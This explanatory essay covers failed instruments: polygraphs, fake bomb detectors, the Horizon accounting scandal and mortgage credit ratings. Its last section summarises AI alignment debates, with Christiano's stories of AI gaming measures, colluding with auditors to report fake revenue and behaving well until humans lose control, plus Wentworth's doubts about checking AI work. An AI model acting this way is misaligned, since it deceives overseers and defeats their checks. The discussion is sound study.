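Deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can count the spies who were discouraged from applying for a job. Based on indirect evidence, the Council thought the polygraph probably deterred some people, but only because they believed it worked. It expected evidence against the test to weaken this effect in the long run, which gives an agency that values deterrence a reason not to study the test too closely. The Council was more worried about security officials who also believed in the test and relaxed other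 precautions. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* recalls that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

The 2011 study found that Pentagon agencies did not treat a failed test as strong evidence. Their rules barred them from punishing people merely for failing. Employees who failed without admitting anything generally kept conditional access to secrets, and months could pass before the next test, often with little other investigation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an agency might test someone repeatedly until it had resolved the matter. These practices protected loyal employees, but they would also have let a spy who failed and said nothing keep his access.

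### How American agencies use it now

The Council's review changed practice in one department, the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The department had expected to test more than 20,000 employees, but reduced this to between 2,000 and 2,500 by testing people only for specific reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

The polygraph remained common in the US government. When Congress restricted employers' use of lie detectors, it exempted government agencies, according to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002). Before the restriction, Senate testimony had estimated that 400,000 workers a year suffered some harm after wrongly failing a test. *CBP Recruitment, Hiring, and Retention* (2024), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says that 30 federal agencies use polygraphs. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency, must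 by law test every applicant for a law enforcement job.

About two-thirds of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applicants who took a lie detector test failed, according to a 2017 Associated Press investigation cited by Fox News. That was roughly twice the failure rate at the FBI and the Secret Service. CBP said that the agencies' standards might differ and that more of its applicants were passing because it had refined its exam. The pass rate rose from 25 to 40 per cent, according to FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes*. These figures don't show how many of those who failed were lying.

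Agencies have also begun to use polygraphs more widely to look for people who talk to journalists. The FBI started doing so in April 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). A year later, its director ordered tests for more than two dozen people, including members of his own security detail, according to a report relayed in Lyn's *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers* (2026). The FBI declined to comment. In 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's planning staff, over leaks about munitions shortages. Testing on this scale was rare in a leak inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over classified stockpiles leak*.

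The polygraph is better suited to a leak inquiry than to screening, because the examiner can ask about a particular event and there are relatively few suspects. Suppose one of 50 people is the leaker, and the test is as accurate as the one in the Council's example. The leaker has an 80 per cent chance of failing, but about eight innocent people will also fail. If the leaker is not among the 50, everyone who fails will be innocent.

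The consequences of failing can also depend on who fails. In July 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the government's cybersecurity agency, failed a polygraph that he needed to pass for access to a secret intelligence programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief's failed polygraph exam* (2026). He may well have been telling the truth, but the Department of Homeland Security's first response was to investigate the staff who had arranged the test, and it suspended their security clearances. Fox News' *Sen. John Kennedy wonders whether a polygraph test would 'explode'* reports that the department maintained he had not failed a "sanctioned" polygraph. He remained in charge until February 2026, and the department cleared the staff the following month.

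### A wand with a swinging aerial

The ADE 651 consisted of a pistol grip with a telescopic aerial on a swivel. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed that it would point to explosives, ivory or 100-dollar bills if the user inserted the right card. According to VICE's *'Magic Wand' Bomb Detector Creator Found Guilty of Fraud* (2013), its supposed range for explosives was 600 yards. It had no power supply. Gizmodo's *ADE-651 Magic Wand Bomb Detector Is a Fraud, Probably Killed Hundreds* describes McCormick as a believer in dowsing, the practice of looking for water with a stick. The GT200, a similar device, turned out to be two pieces of plastic with no electronic circuits.

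The aerial moved because the user moved it. A rod that swings freely on a nearly level hinge will turn with a very slight tilt of the wrist, which the person holding it may not notice. If he suspects a driver, he may unconsciously turn the aerial towards the car and then take its movement as independent evidence. Prachatai English compares believers in the GT200 with the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious movements by the people questioning it.

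A soldier who was good at picking out suspicious drivers could find real bombs with a fake detector. Its aerial would often point at the right cars, and a search would seem to confirm that it worked, even though he could have chosen the same cars without it. The GT200 got the credit for many such discoveries in southern Thailand, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*.

Soldiers at checkpoints seldom learned when they had missed a bomb. A driver who got through with one would set it off somewhere else, and if he had passed several checkpoints, people might not know which of them had used the wand on his car. Suppose soldiers check 1,000 cars a day, one car in 100,000 carries a bomb, and the wand points at one car in 20 at random. A car with a bomb arrives once every 100 days on average, and the soldiers miss 19 out of 20 of them. Yet the wand gives the correct result for about 95 per cent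 of cars, because nearly all of them are harmless and it usually does not point.

### Twenty tests in Thailand

Thai doubts about the GT200 bomb detector grew in late 2009, when it failed to detect a car bomb that killed one person and injured dozens. In January 2010 the British government warned other countries that the device was wholly ineffective. The Thai science ministry then ran a double-blind test, in which neither the users nor their supervisors knew where the explosives were. Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) reports that users picked the right box 4 times out of 20. Random guessing would average four successes with five boxes, or five with four boxes.

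Twenty trials were enough to refute the claim that the GT200 was highly accurate. If it had found the right box even half the time, it would have had less than a 1% chance of scoring four or fewer. A buyer needs only a day or two to test a detector that supposedly works in almost every case, whereas a tool only slightly better than guesswork takes years to assess. Thailand had spent about 1 billion baht on the GT200 before its government tested it.

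The prime minister stopped further purchases, but security forces kept using the devices they had. Troops worried that relying on them was dangerous, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* (2010). The blog Sniffex Questions (2010) recounts that at least three police officers had already died in a bombing after a GT200 indicated no explosives. False alarms also did harm. Motherboard cites leaked American embassy cables that blamed the GT200 and a similar device, the Alpha 6, for hundreds of people being imprisoned for possessing illegal substances.

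More than a decade later, in 2021 and 2022, the Thai army paid a government laboratory 10,000 baht per device to test 757 GT200s and confirm that they were useless, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022). By then the armed forces were trying to recover money from suppliers. One court sentenced a distributor to nine years in prison, but another cleared a supplier for lack of evidence that its executives knew the device was faulty, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*. Sellers of credence goods can escape liability if they believe the product works or if nobody can prove that they don't.

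### Five years at Iraqi checkpoints

Iraq bought thousands of ADE 651s for up to $60,000 each. *Iraq Counts on Magic Wands to Stop ISIS* (Siegel, 2015) puts the total at $85 million for 2007 to 2009. View from LL2's *R v McCormick* cites a figure of $122 million from the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, and says McCormick may have paid as much as $92 million of it back to Iraqi officials in bribes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the $85.6 million that GPS Daily says he earned from the fraud.

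The British investigation began after British and American officers contacted British police liaison officers in Iraq, according to Sandboxx's *The ADE 651 bomb detector was one of the worst cases*. Police arrested McCormick in 2010. A London jury convicted him of fraud in April 2013, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in May.

StrategyPage (2013) reports that Iraqi police were still using the wands months after Britain told the Iraqi government that the devices did not work. After the trial, the Iraqi government promised to phase them out. Five months later, police still had them at checkpoints in Baghdad on a day when car bombs killed 55 people, according to *Iraq still using bogus bomb detectors*. Siegel reports that police and soldiers were carrying them in May 2015, more than five years after the British warning.

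Violence in Iraq killed more than 4,500 people in the five months after McCormick's conviction. The checkpoints depended on accurate detection, which the wands could not provide, but no one can tell how many of the dead a working detector would have saved, since some attackers would have avoided the checkpoints or got past them anyway.

Iraq's use of the wands is in that respect stronger evidence than most oracles that a society can go on depending on a worthless tool. But it is only a partial counterexample to the claim that useful tools limit a society's complexity. Iraq depended on the wands for one task, and soldiers could also search cars by hand. The wands could also be checked, since the government could have hidden explosives in a few boxes, as Thailand did, and found that the wands did not work.

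### Why the instruments lasted

Because spies and bombs are rare, the failures of good instruments can go unnoticed, as those of bad ones do. Soldiers with a detector that found nine bombs in ten would still spend nearly all their time checking harmless cars, much as they did with the ADE 651. If the detector wore out, they might not notice for months. An imperfect instrument therefore needs regular tests with hidden targets as much as one suspected of not working at all.

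Bribery is most useful to the seller of a worthless device, because a plastic handle costs almost nothing to make and leaves more of a $60,000 price to share with officials. Makers of real detectors, even mediocre ones, can also pay bribes, but development and manufacturing costs leave them less to offer. A court convicted the Iraqi general Jihad al-Jabiri over the purchases, and Sandboxx reports allegations that bribed officials suppressed an earlier Iraqi investigation. However, bribery doesn't seem to explain the polygraph's survival, and it cannot explain why soldiers believed in the wands.

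The money already spent on a tool should not affect whether people keep using it. But an official who withdraws a bomb detector admits that he wasted money and that people may have died because they trusted it. The longer he waits, the worse that admission becomes. Agencies have also invested heavily in polygraphs. According to Mother Jones, there were more than 500 federal examiners by 2002. But agencies can cut back on polygraphs more easily because the test has some accuracy. The Department of Energy cut its planned testing by about 90% without having to call the polygraph a fraud.

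Deterrence probably keeps an imperfect instrument in use for longer than a worthless one. A bomber who hears about McCormick's trial knows that the wand cannot detect his bomb, but a spy who reads the Council's report learns only that he might pass a polygraph, perhaps with training in how to control his reactions. That uncertainty may keep him from applying, and it lets an agency defend the test without claiming that it catches most spies.

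Users can also blame the operator, much as the Azande blamed a failed poison oracle on a broken taboo. This was easy with the wands, because the aerial's movement depended on how someone held it. It is also easy with the polygraph, because results can vary with the examiner's questions and the atmosphere the examiner creates. When an instrument is imperfect, the operator is sometimes at fault, so the excuse is harder to dismiss. A blind test largely solves this problem if the seller chooses the operator. In 2008 the magician and sceptic James Randi offered McCormick's company $1 million if the ADE 651 could pass a scientific test, but nobody from the company accepted.

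## Investigations of the Horizon accounts and credit ratings

Unlike the fake bomb detectors, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system was right most of the time, and credit ratings of mortgage securities seemed to be right for years. Contracts also obliged sub-postmasters to accept Horizon's figures to keep their branches open, and American banks and investment funds needed ratings to comply with regulations.

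### How software faults looked like theft

Sub-postmasters run post office branches, often inside their own shops, under contract with the Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If a sub-postmaster counted less cash than Horizon had calculated, he had a shortfall.

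If a fault raised the amount of cash Horizon expected a branch to hold, the resulting shortfall looked the same as theft. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen did not clear when the user pressed Enter, so the user kept pressing it, and Horizon entered the delivery four times. The branch then seemed to be missing £24,000 that had never existed. An earlier fault could make Horizon count a transfer between two tills twice.

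Even rare faults can ruin many people. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and Horizon produces a serious false shortfall in one balance out of 1,000. It would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still create 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft by sub-postmasters caused as many, half of all serious shortfalls would be false. A jury told only the 99.9 per cent figure might think the defendant was almost certainly guilty, which is the same mistake as assuming that most people who fail a polygraph screening are spies.

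### Why sub-postmasters could not check the records

A sub-postmaster could count his cash, but the fault was in the Horizon figure he compared it with. Fujitsu held the full transaction records and the logs of known errors. Horizon also gave him no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. At the end of each accounting period, he had to pay the shortfall or agree to owe it before he could carry on trading. Some sub-postmasters falsely declared that their cash matched Horizon's figure, which exposed them to charges of false accounting even if no money was missing.

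The Post Office was the alleged victim and brought most of the prosecutions itself, and defendants had to seek the records through it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon, but the trial went ahead without much of it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

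Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. This should have worried the Post Office, but it did not prove that Horizon was faulty, because a better accounting system would also expose more theft. To tell the two explanations apart, someone had to compare a sample of disputed shortfalls with Fujitsu's full records. Guilty pleas made this seem less necessary, since each one appeared to confirm that Horizon was right.

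### The presumption that computers work

The law of evidence did little to help defendants. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had let courts admit a computer record only if there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly, unless its faults had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

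That first step was very hard for a sub-postmaster. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A defendant might therefore have to show that something was wrong before anyone would give him the records he needed to show it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that most sub-postmasters also lacked the technical and accounting skills to find a fault.

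It isn't clear how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. But a presumption can influence a trial without anyone mentioning it, because lawyers on both sides know what they will have to prove.

The old law did not reliably protect defendants either. In 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen of stealing £6,000. Her case involved Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. By February 2026 no court had overturned a Capture conviction. Requiring a witness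 to vouch for a computer achieves little if the witness has not looked for faults or does not know where to look.

### The 2019 judgments and the public inquiry

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led a group of 555 claimants who sued the Post Office. In March 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that sub-postmasters' contracts did not make them liable for every shortfall that Horizon showed. In December he found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

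Fujitsu's own logs of known errors were central to the case. The claimants obtained them only by suing, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its defence, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. A single defendant accused of taking a few thousand pounds could not have afforded litigation on that scale. The logs also show that people at Fujitsu could trace many of the errors, so Horizon was not opaque in the way some AI systems are, but the sub-postmasters had no access to what Fujitsu's staff knew.

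More than 100 people won appeals against Horizon convictions before Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 that quashed about 900 more. In July 2025 the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation. It found that at least 59 people had considered suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves as a result of what happened, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The inquiry also found that Post Office managers should have known about the faults but continued to say the system was accurate.

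Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026. The government has announced an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported in mid-2026 that the rest of the inquiry's report would not appear before September, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending criminal charges.

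### Where reform of the presumption stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested that reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device only records, such as text messages. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, even though a breathalyser also calculates its result. The ministry warned that cases might take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer worked correctly.

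In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The following month she proposed a more flexible way to abolish the presumption. Courts could have accepted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove in every routine case that the computer worked.

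She withdrew both proposals, the second after the minister favoured changing the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, complained that this would leave the absurd presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister about countries with stricter rules. Germany, for example, requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. He noted that criminal courts in such countries had continued to function.

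The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee put hearsay evidence from computers on its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). At its next meeting, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, according to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026). The presumption about computers is also common law. New rules might therefore help defendants get records or challenge a system, but they probably cannot abolish the presumption.

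Restoring the old test might not be enough for newer systems. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated because criminal justice agencies now use AI systems whose outputs are uncertain by design. Such a system can run as its makers intended and still give a wrong answer in a particular case, so asking whether it was "operating properly" does not catch these errors.

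### How two risky loans can produce a safe security

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the top grade. Before 2008 they gave it to thousands of securities made from risky mortgages. In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford explain how such ratings could be justified and why they were so easy to get wrong.

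In their simplest example, two loans each promise to pay $1 and each has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing. A bank pools the loans and sells two claims on the pool, each for $1. The junior claim bears the first loss, so it fails if either loan fails. The senior claim fails only if both do. Its safety therefore depends on whether the loans tend to fail together:

| | Independent loans | Perfectly correlated loans |
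|---|---|---|
| Junior claim fails | 19% | 10% |
| Senior claim fails | 1% | 10% |

Pooling therefore has the same weakness as voting among tools that share their errors. At a given correlation, the chance that both loans fail is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each loan's chance of failing and ρ is the correlation between failures. With p at 10 per cent, a correlation of just 0.2 raises the senior claim's risk from 1 to 2.8 per cent.

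The expected loss on the whole pool is 20 cents in every case, because correlation only changes how often the losses occur together. An agency can therefore estimate the average failure rate of mortgages correctly but badly misjudge the risk of the senior claim.

Mortgage failures were correlated mainly through house prices. While prices rose, borrowers who could not keep up their payments could usually sell the house or refinance, so few loans failed. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers lost both options at once. Data from a million loans in good years could not show how often this would happen, because each year was closer to a single observation than to a million independent ones.

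Banks then repeated the process by buying many of the lower-rated slices of mortgage securities, pooling them and selling new claims called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). In the two-loan example, a senior claim on two independent junior claims would fail 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6 per cent, of the time. If all the loans were perfectly correlated, it would fail 10 per cent of the time. The agencies generally based CDO ratings on the ratings they had already given the mortgage securities inside them, so a mistake in the first rating carried over into the second.

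A former Moody's manager told Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency had estimated correlations between mortgage securities by asking its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. The resulting models were mathematically elaborate but depended on guesses that nobody could check until house prices fell.

### Who paid for ratings and who had to use them

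Until the 1970s, it was mostly investors who paid for ratings. Later the agencies charged the issuers, the companies selling the debt. An issuer could ask more than one agency how it would rate a security and then choose between them. If one agency would give triple-A to $350 million of a $500 million pool and another would give it to $400 million, the issuer would prefer the second, because triple-A claims sell for more. The stricter agency might then lose the fee. Moody's earned $199 million from rating structured products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006, when those ratings brought in 44 per cent of its revenue.

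Competition between agencies did not favor accurate ratings. An agency was paid when the security was sold, whereas investors might lose money years later. Agencies cared about their reputations, since a rating nobody believed would be worthless to an issuer. But they had earned those reputations by rating companies, whose defaults they had recorded for decades, and that was weak evidence that they could rate CDOs.

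Regulators also created demand for ratings. American money-market funds, for example, could hold only highly rated short-term debt. Under a 2001 rule, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of securities with one of the top two ratings. With $4 million of capital, it could hold $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of triple-A securities made from mortgages. A bank could therefore expand by exchanging its mortgages for these securities, even if the underlying loans were the same.

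A fund manager could satisfy the rules by buying any triple-A security, whether or not the rating was accurate. He might prefer one that other investors doubted, because their doubts meant it paid more interest. But the people whose savings he managed needed the rating to be accurate.

### What the downgrades showed

In its 2011 report, the commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's had rated triple-A between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, Moody's gave that rating to 30 of them every working day. Of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A that year, Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent, and it downgraded 73 per cent to junk (speculative grade).

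However, a security can be downgraded without causing a loss. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig studied mortgage securities issued up to 2008 and found that those rated triple-A had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. Government support for the housing market and the banks probably reduced these losses. The study did not cover CDOs, many of which lost far more. The ratings of ordinary mortgage securities were therefore not worthless, although investors had expected triple-A debt to lose almost nothing.

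### Whether the collapse confirms a limit on complexity

These ratings are a better test than oracles of the claim that useful tools limit a society's complexity, because the market depended on the ratings' accuracy. Between 2003 and 2007, according to the commission, financiers created $4 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and nearly $700 billion of CDOs that contained them. Lenders, bankers, insurers and fund managers each did a specialised part of the work, and many relied on the same ratings. The market was this complex in 2006 even though the ratings did not work, so its complexity was not evidence that they did.

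The collapse of the CDO market is some evidence that the limit exists, because the market failed where it depended most on estimates that nobody had been able to check. But other weaknesses contributed. Banks had borrowed heavily and often had to renew their loans every few days, so they could fail even if their securities would eventually have paid out. Three members of the commission who dissented from its report named ten essential causes of the crisis, and failures in rating and securitisation were only one of the ten. With the same ratings and less borrowing, the losses might have been painful without causing a general panic.

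The delay is a more serious problem for the claim. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that house prices will fall across the country, and that the market fails whenever they do. The market then has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years and an even chance of lasting nearly 23. If the claim is only that the market must fail eventually, even two decades of survival cannot count against it. The claim needs to include an estimate of how soon a bad tool should cause trouble, which depends on how often events test the tool.

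A long delay can also make the failure worse. A market that grows by 25 per cent a year will be more than nine times as large after ten years, and far more people will rely on it. The early years look like evidence of success, so they attract more money before the ratings have faced a real test.

Society as a whole survived the collapse. American output fell by about 4 per cent and unemployment reached 10 per cent, but farms, hospitals and most businesses kept working, and the government could use resources from the rest of the economy to rescue banks. As in the theoretical example of the society with an oracle, the limit applied to the part that depended on right answers, and the surplus elsewhere helped absorb the loss.

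Horizon is even harder to reconcile with a simple limit on dependence. The Post Office was still using a version of it in 2025, a quarter of a century after introducing it. Horizon recorded most transactions correctly, and sub-postmasters paid for many of the errors out of their own savings. An institution can survive its tool's mistakes by making other people pay for them, so judging Horizon only by the Post Office's survival would miss the damage.

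### What changed in credit ratings after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American regulators to replace the credit ratings in their rules with other ways to judge whether a debt was safe. It also created an office to inspect the rating agencies. European agencies came under a single regulator in 2011. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. These payments made the agencies bear some of the cost of bad ratings, but only years after they had collected their fees.

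Congress also considered having an independent board choose which agency would rate each structured security, so that issuers could not shop for the best grade. The Securities and Exchange Commission studied the idea but never adopted it. Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the three largest agencies produce more than 90% of all ratings. International bank rules still use ratings in many countries, partly because smaller banks cannot easily assess every borrower themselves.

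## AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge

Sub-postmasters could not see why Horizon was wrong, but Fujitsu's staff could trace many of its errors. AI systems now do some work, such as writing large programs, that even their makers cannot fully check. Some writers expect people to notice and correct the failures that matter, while others expect the worst failures to go unnoticed. Evidence from actual use is recent, and most of it concerns software and medicine.

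### Measures that drift away from what people want

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano distinguished goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can try far more strategies than people can and keep whichever ones score best.

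Suppose a police force has 100 officers and wants to reduce both the crimes that victims report and the ones they don't. If n officers working on either kind do √n units of good, the force does the most good by putting 50 on each, for a total of 14.1 units. If the public judges the force only on reported crime, the force will put all 100 officers on that. Its score rises from 7.1 to 10, but the total good it does falls from 14.1 to 10. Now suppose AI lets each officer do the work of two. With everyone still on reported crime, the force does √200, or 14.1, units of good. That is the same total as under the original even split, but its score is twice what it was then. The public has no obvious reason to complain, although an even split would now do 20 units.

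In this example the town loses only the good that the force could have done. Christiano expected real harm eventually, because corrupting a measure can be the most effective way to improve it. Police can reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies can raise profits by manipulating their customers. He thought people would correct such abuses for a while by choosing better measures. As the economy became more complicated, people would need AI to design the corrections too, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. The essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only until people can no longer recover from losing control of them.

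*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, describes a hypothetical version of the slow failure in detail. AI systems design factories that people do not understand, so people judge a factory by whether its products sell and an investment by whether their accounts grow. They discover some early failures, such as an AI financial adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and an automated factory colluding with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. Engineers respond by penalising the systems whenever someone later discovers a fraud, and by adding cameras, sensors and audits. These remedies work, and people become healthier, happier and safer by every measure they have.

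Machines build and run the sensors, so people eventually cannot tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Warnings also become useless, because AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in terms people understand, while other auditors report nothing wrong. The system for detecting problems eventually breaks down, but its reports still look perfect.

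In this story, a society depends on accuracy, can no longer check it and still flourishes for years, which would bring the two claims about complex societies into conflict. The story is fiction, though, and Christiano did not think it the most likely future. He assumed that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, was somewhat harder than he expected, and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that in his median outcome, people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

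*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that even the slow failure is likely enough to worry about, though it does not claim that any of its objections is decisive. It reads Christiano's argument as requiring a much larger gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals for AI than for human institutions. Companies and governments already pursue goals that are easy to measure, and they have not yet strayed as far from what people want as his scenario requires.

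### Cheap work that looks good enough

Christiano's AI systems are extremely capable, whereas in *Slopworld 2035*, a story by the blogger titotal, AI remains mediocre but replaces experts because it is cheap and persuasive. A company called Vastum dismisses nearly all the architects at a firm it has bought and offers a chatbot instead. A property developer describes the apartment block he wants, likes the pictures and has it built. The basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, and the design has no boiler room. The tenants get black mould and enormous cooling bills. Even after paying for some of the repairs, the developer makes more money than he would have with human architects.

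Vastum survives in the story because the usual economic pressures are missing. The tenants suffer from the bad design but did not choose the architect, and a housing shortage keeps them from moving. Vastum loses money on its designs, but investors cover the losses because they expect the AI to improve. As other industries follow, companies dismiss the people who could have found the mistakes. The story ends when an AI warning system mistakes balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

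titotal thinks the full scenario very unlikely. It would require better AI than existed at the time of writing, a public much readier to accept it, and a small group of rich people powerful enough to overcome the opposition. But titotal also argues that it requires far less of AI than most stories of disaster, and that AI which shared human values could still cause it by being incompetent. Improvements in AI would not remove the danger if people's confidence in it grew faster than its abilities, which is the gap that *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls calibration debt.

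Checking fails for different reasons in the two stories. A competent architect would have noticed within minutes that the building had no boiler room, so the events of *Slopworld* could happen only if people neglected checks they could easily make, as buyers of the fake bomb detectors did. In Christiano's story, people make every check they can think of, but the checks stop working.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

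If checking work is much easier than doing it, people can safely delegate a lot of it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Christiano to whether checking is that much easier. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Makers have no reason to fix faults that buyers do not look for. Wentworth expected people who delegated AI safety research to AI to have the same trouble, because they would not know what to look for either.

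A commenter replied that when he learned more about popular products, he usually found clever solutions to problems he had never thought of. He added that someone who studied almost anything thoroughly enough could find room for improvement, but that a shopper can make a good purchase without finding every fault.

Other researchers objected that Wentworth had confused the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. They argued that someone who cannot fully judge a refrigerator would find it even harder to build one, so the difficulty of judging refrigerators is no reason to build one instead of buying it.

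Some mathematical answers, such as the factors of 8,051, are easier to check than to find. Others are easier to produce than to check. For example, it is easy to multiply two primes together, but someone who sees only the result may need to factor it to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for numbers with many hundreds of digits. Checking becomes easy if the person who made the number also provides the factors. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends partly on the evidence that comes with it.

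Christiano's argument relies on the client being able to refuse work they cannot assess. For example, a client who cannot tell whether a program will ever finish running can refuse it and ask for one that obviously will, so a worker who wants to be paid has to supply work that the client can assess.

Wentworth answered that for many practical questions nobody knows what evidence to ask for. He could not write down a test for which refrigerator best served his own long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part does, as in Kremer's model. When the product fails at launch, the worker who built the backup yellow connector cannot tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project.

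They also disagreed about faults that someone might hide on purpose. Establishing that a large program has no security holes is extremely hard. Christiano pointed out that confirming a particular hole is usually quite easy once somebody has found it, so people can use AI systems to look for faults in other AI systems' work. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He observes that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code but can much more easily judge whether a suspected bug is real.

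Suppose a program of 100,000 lines has 20 security holes, and an AI reviewer lists 30 suspicious places, 18 of which are real holes. A programmer can inspect those 30 places instead of all 100,000 lines. He fixes the 18 holes but does not know about the other two. This is an excellent result for a website that publishes recipes, but it may not be for a bank, because a thief needs only one hole to break in.

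The same difference in stakes underlies much of the argument about AI safety. Wentworth thinks that a single property can prevent delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot verify it. His example is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving them. One critic replied that developers can detect some forms of deception, and could use what they learn from the simple forms to change how they train AI and to study the more complicated ones. This reply is convincing for faults that can occur a few times without disaster, but much less so if nobody could recover from the first serious failure.

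Christiano asked for examples of software with a security hole that people could not recognise even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth said that the lack of such examples proved little, since people would seldom notice them even if they were common. His logic is sound, but the same reasoning would let him dismiss almost any evidence against his view. Outside help sometimes settles such questions, as it did when the courts obtained Fujitsu's error logs.

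### Answers without explanations

Even someone who can check a tool's results may lose something by not understanding how it works. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls this loss "intellectual debt". Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and patients benefited from it for nearly a century before scientists explained, in 1995, how it worked. Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth taking on, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he expects machine learning to create intellectual debt in many fields at once.

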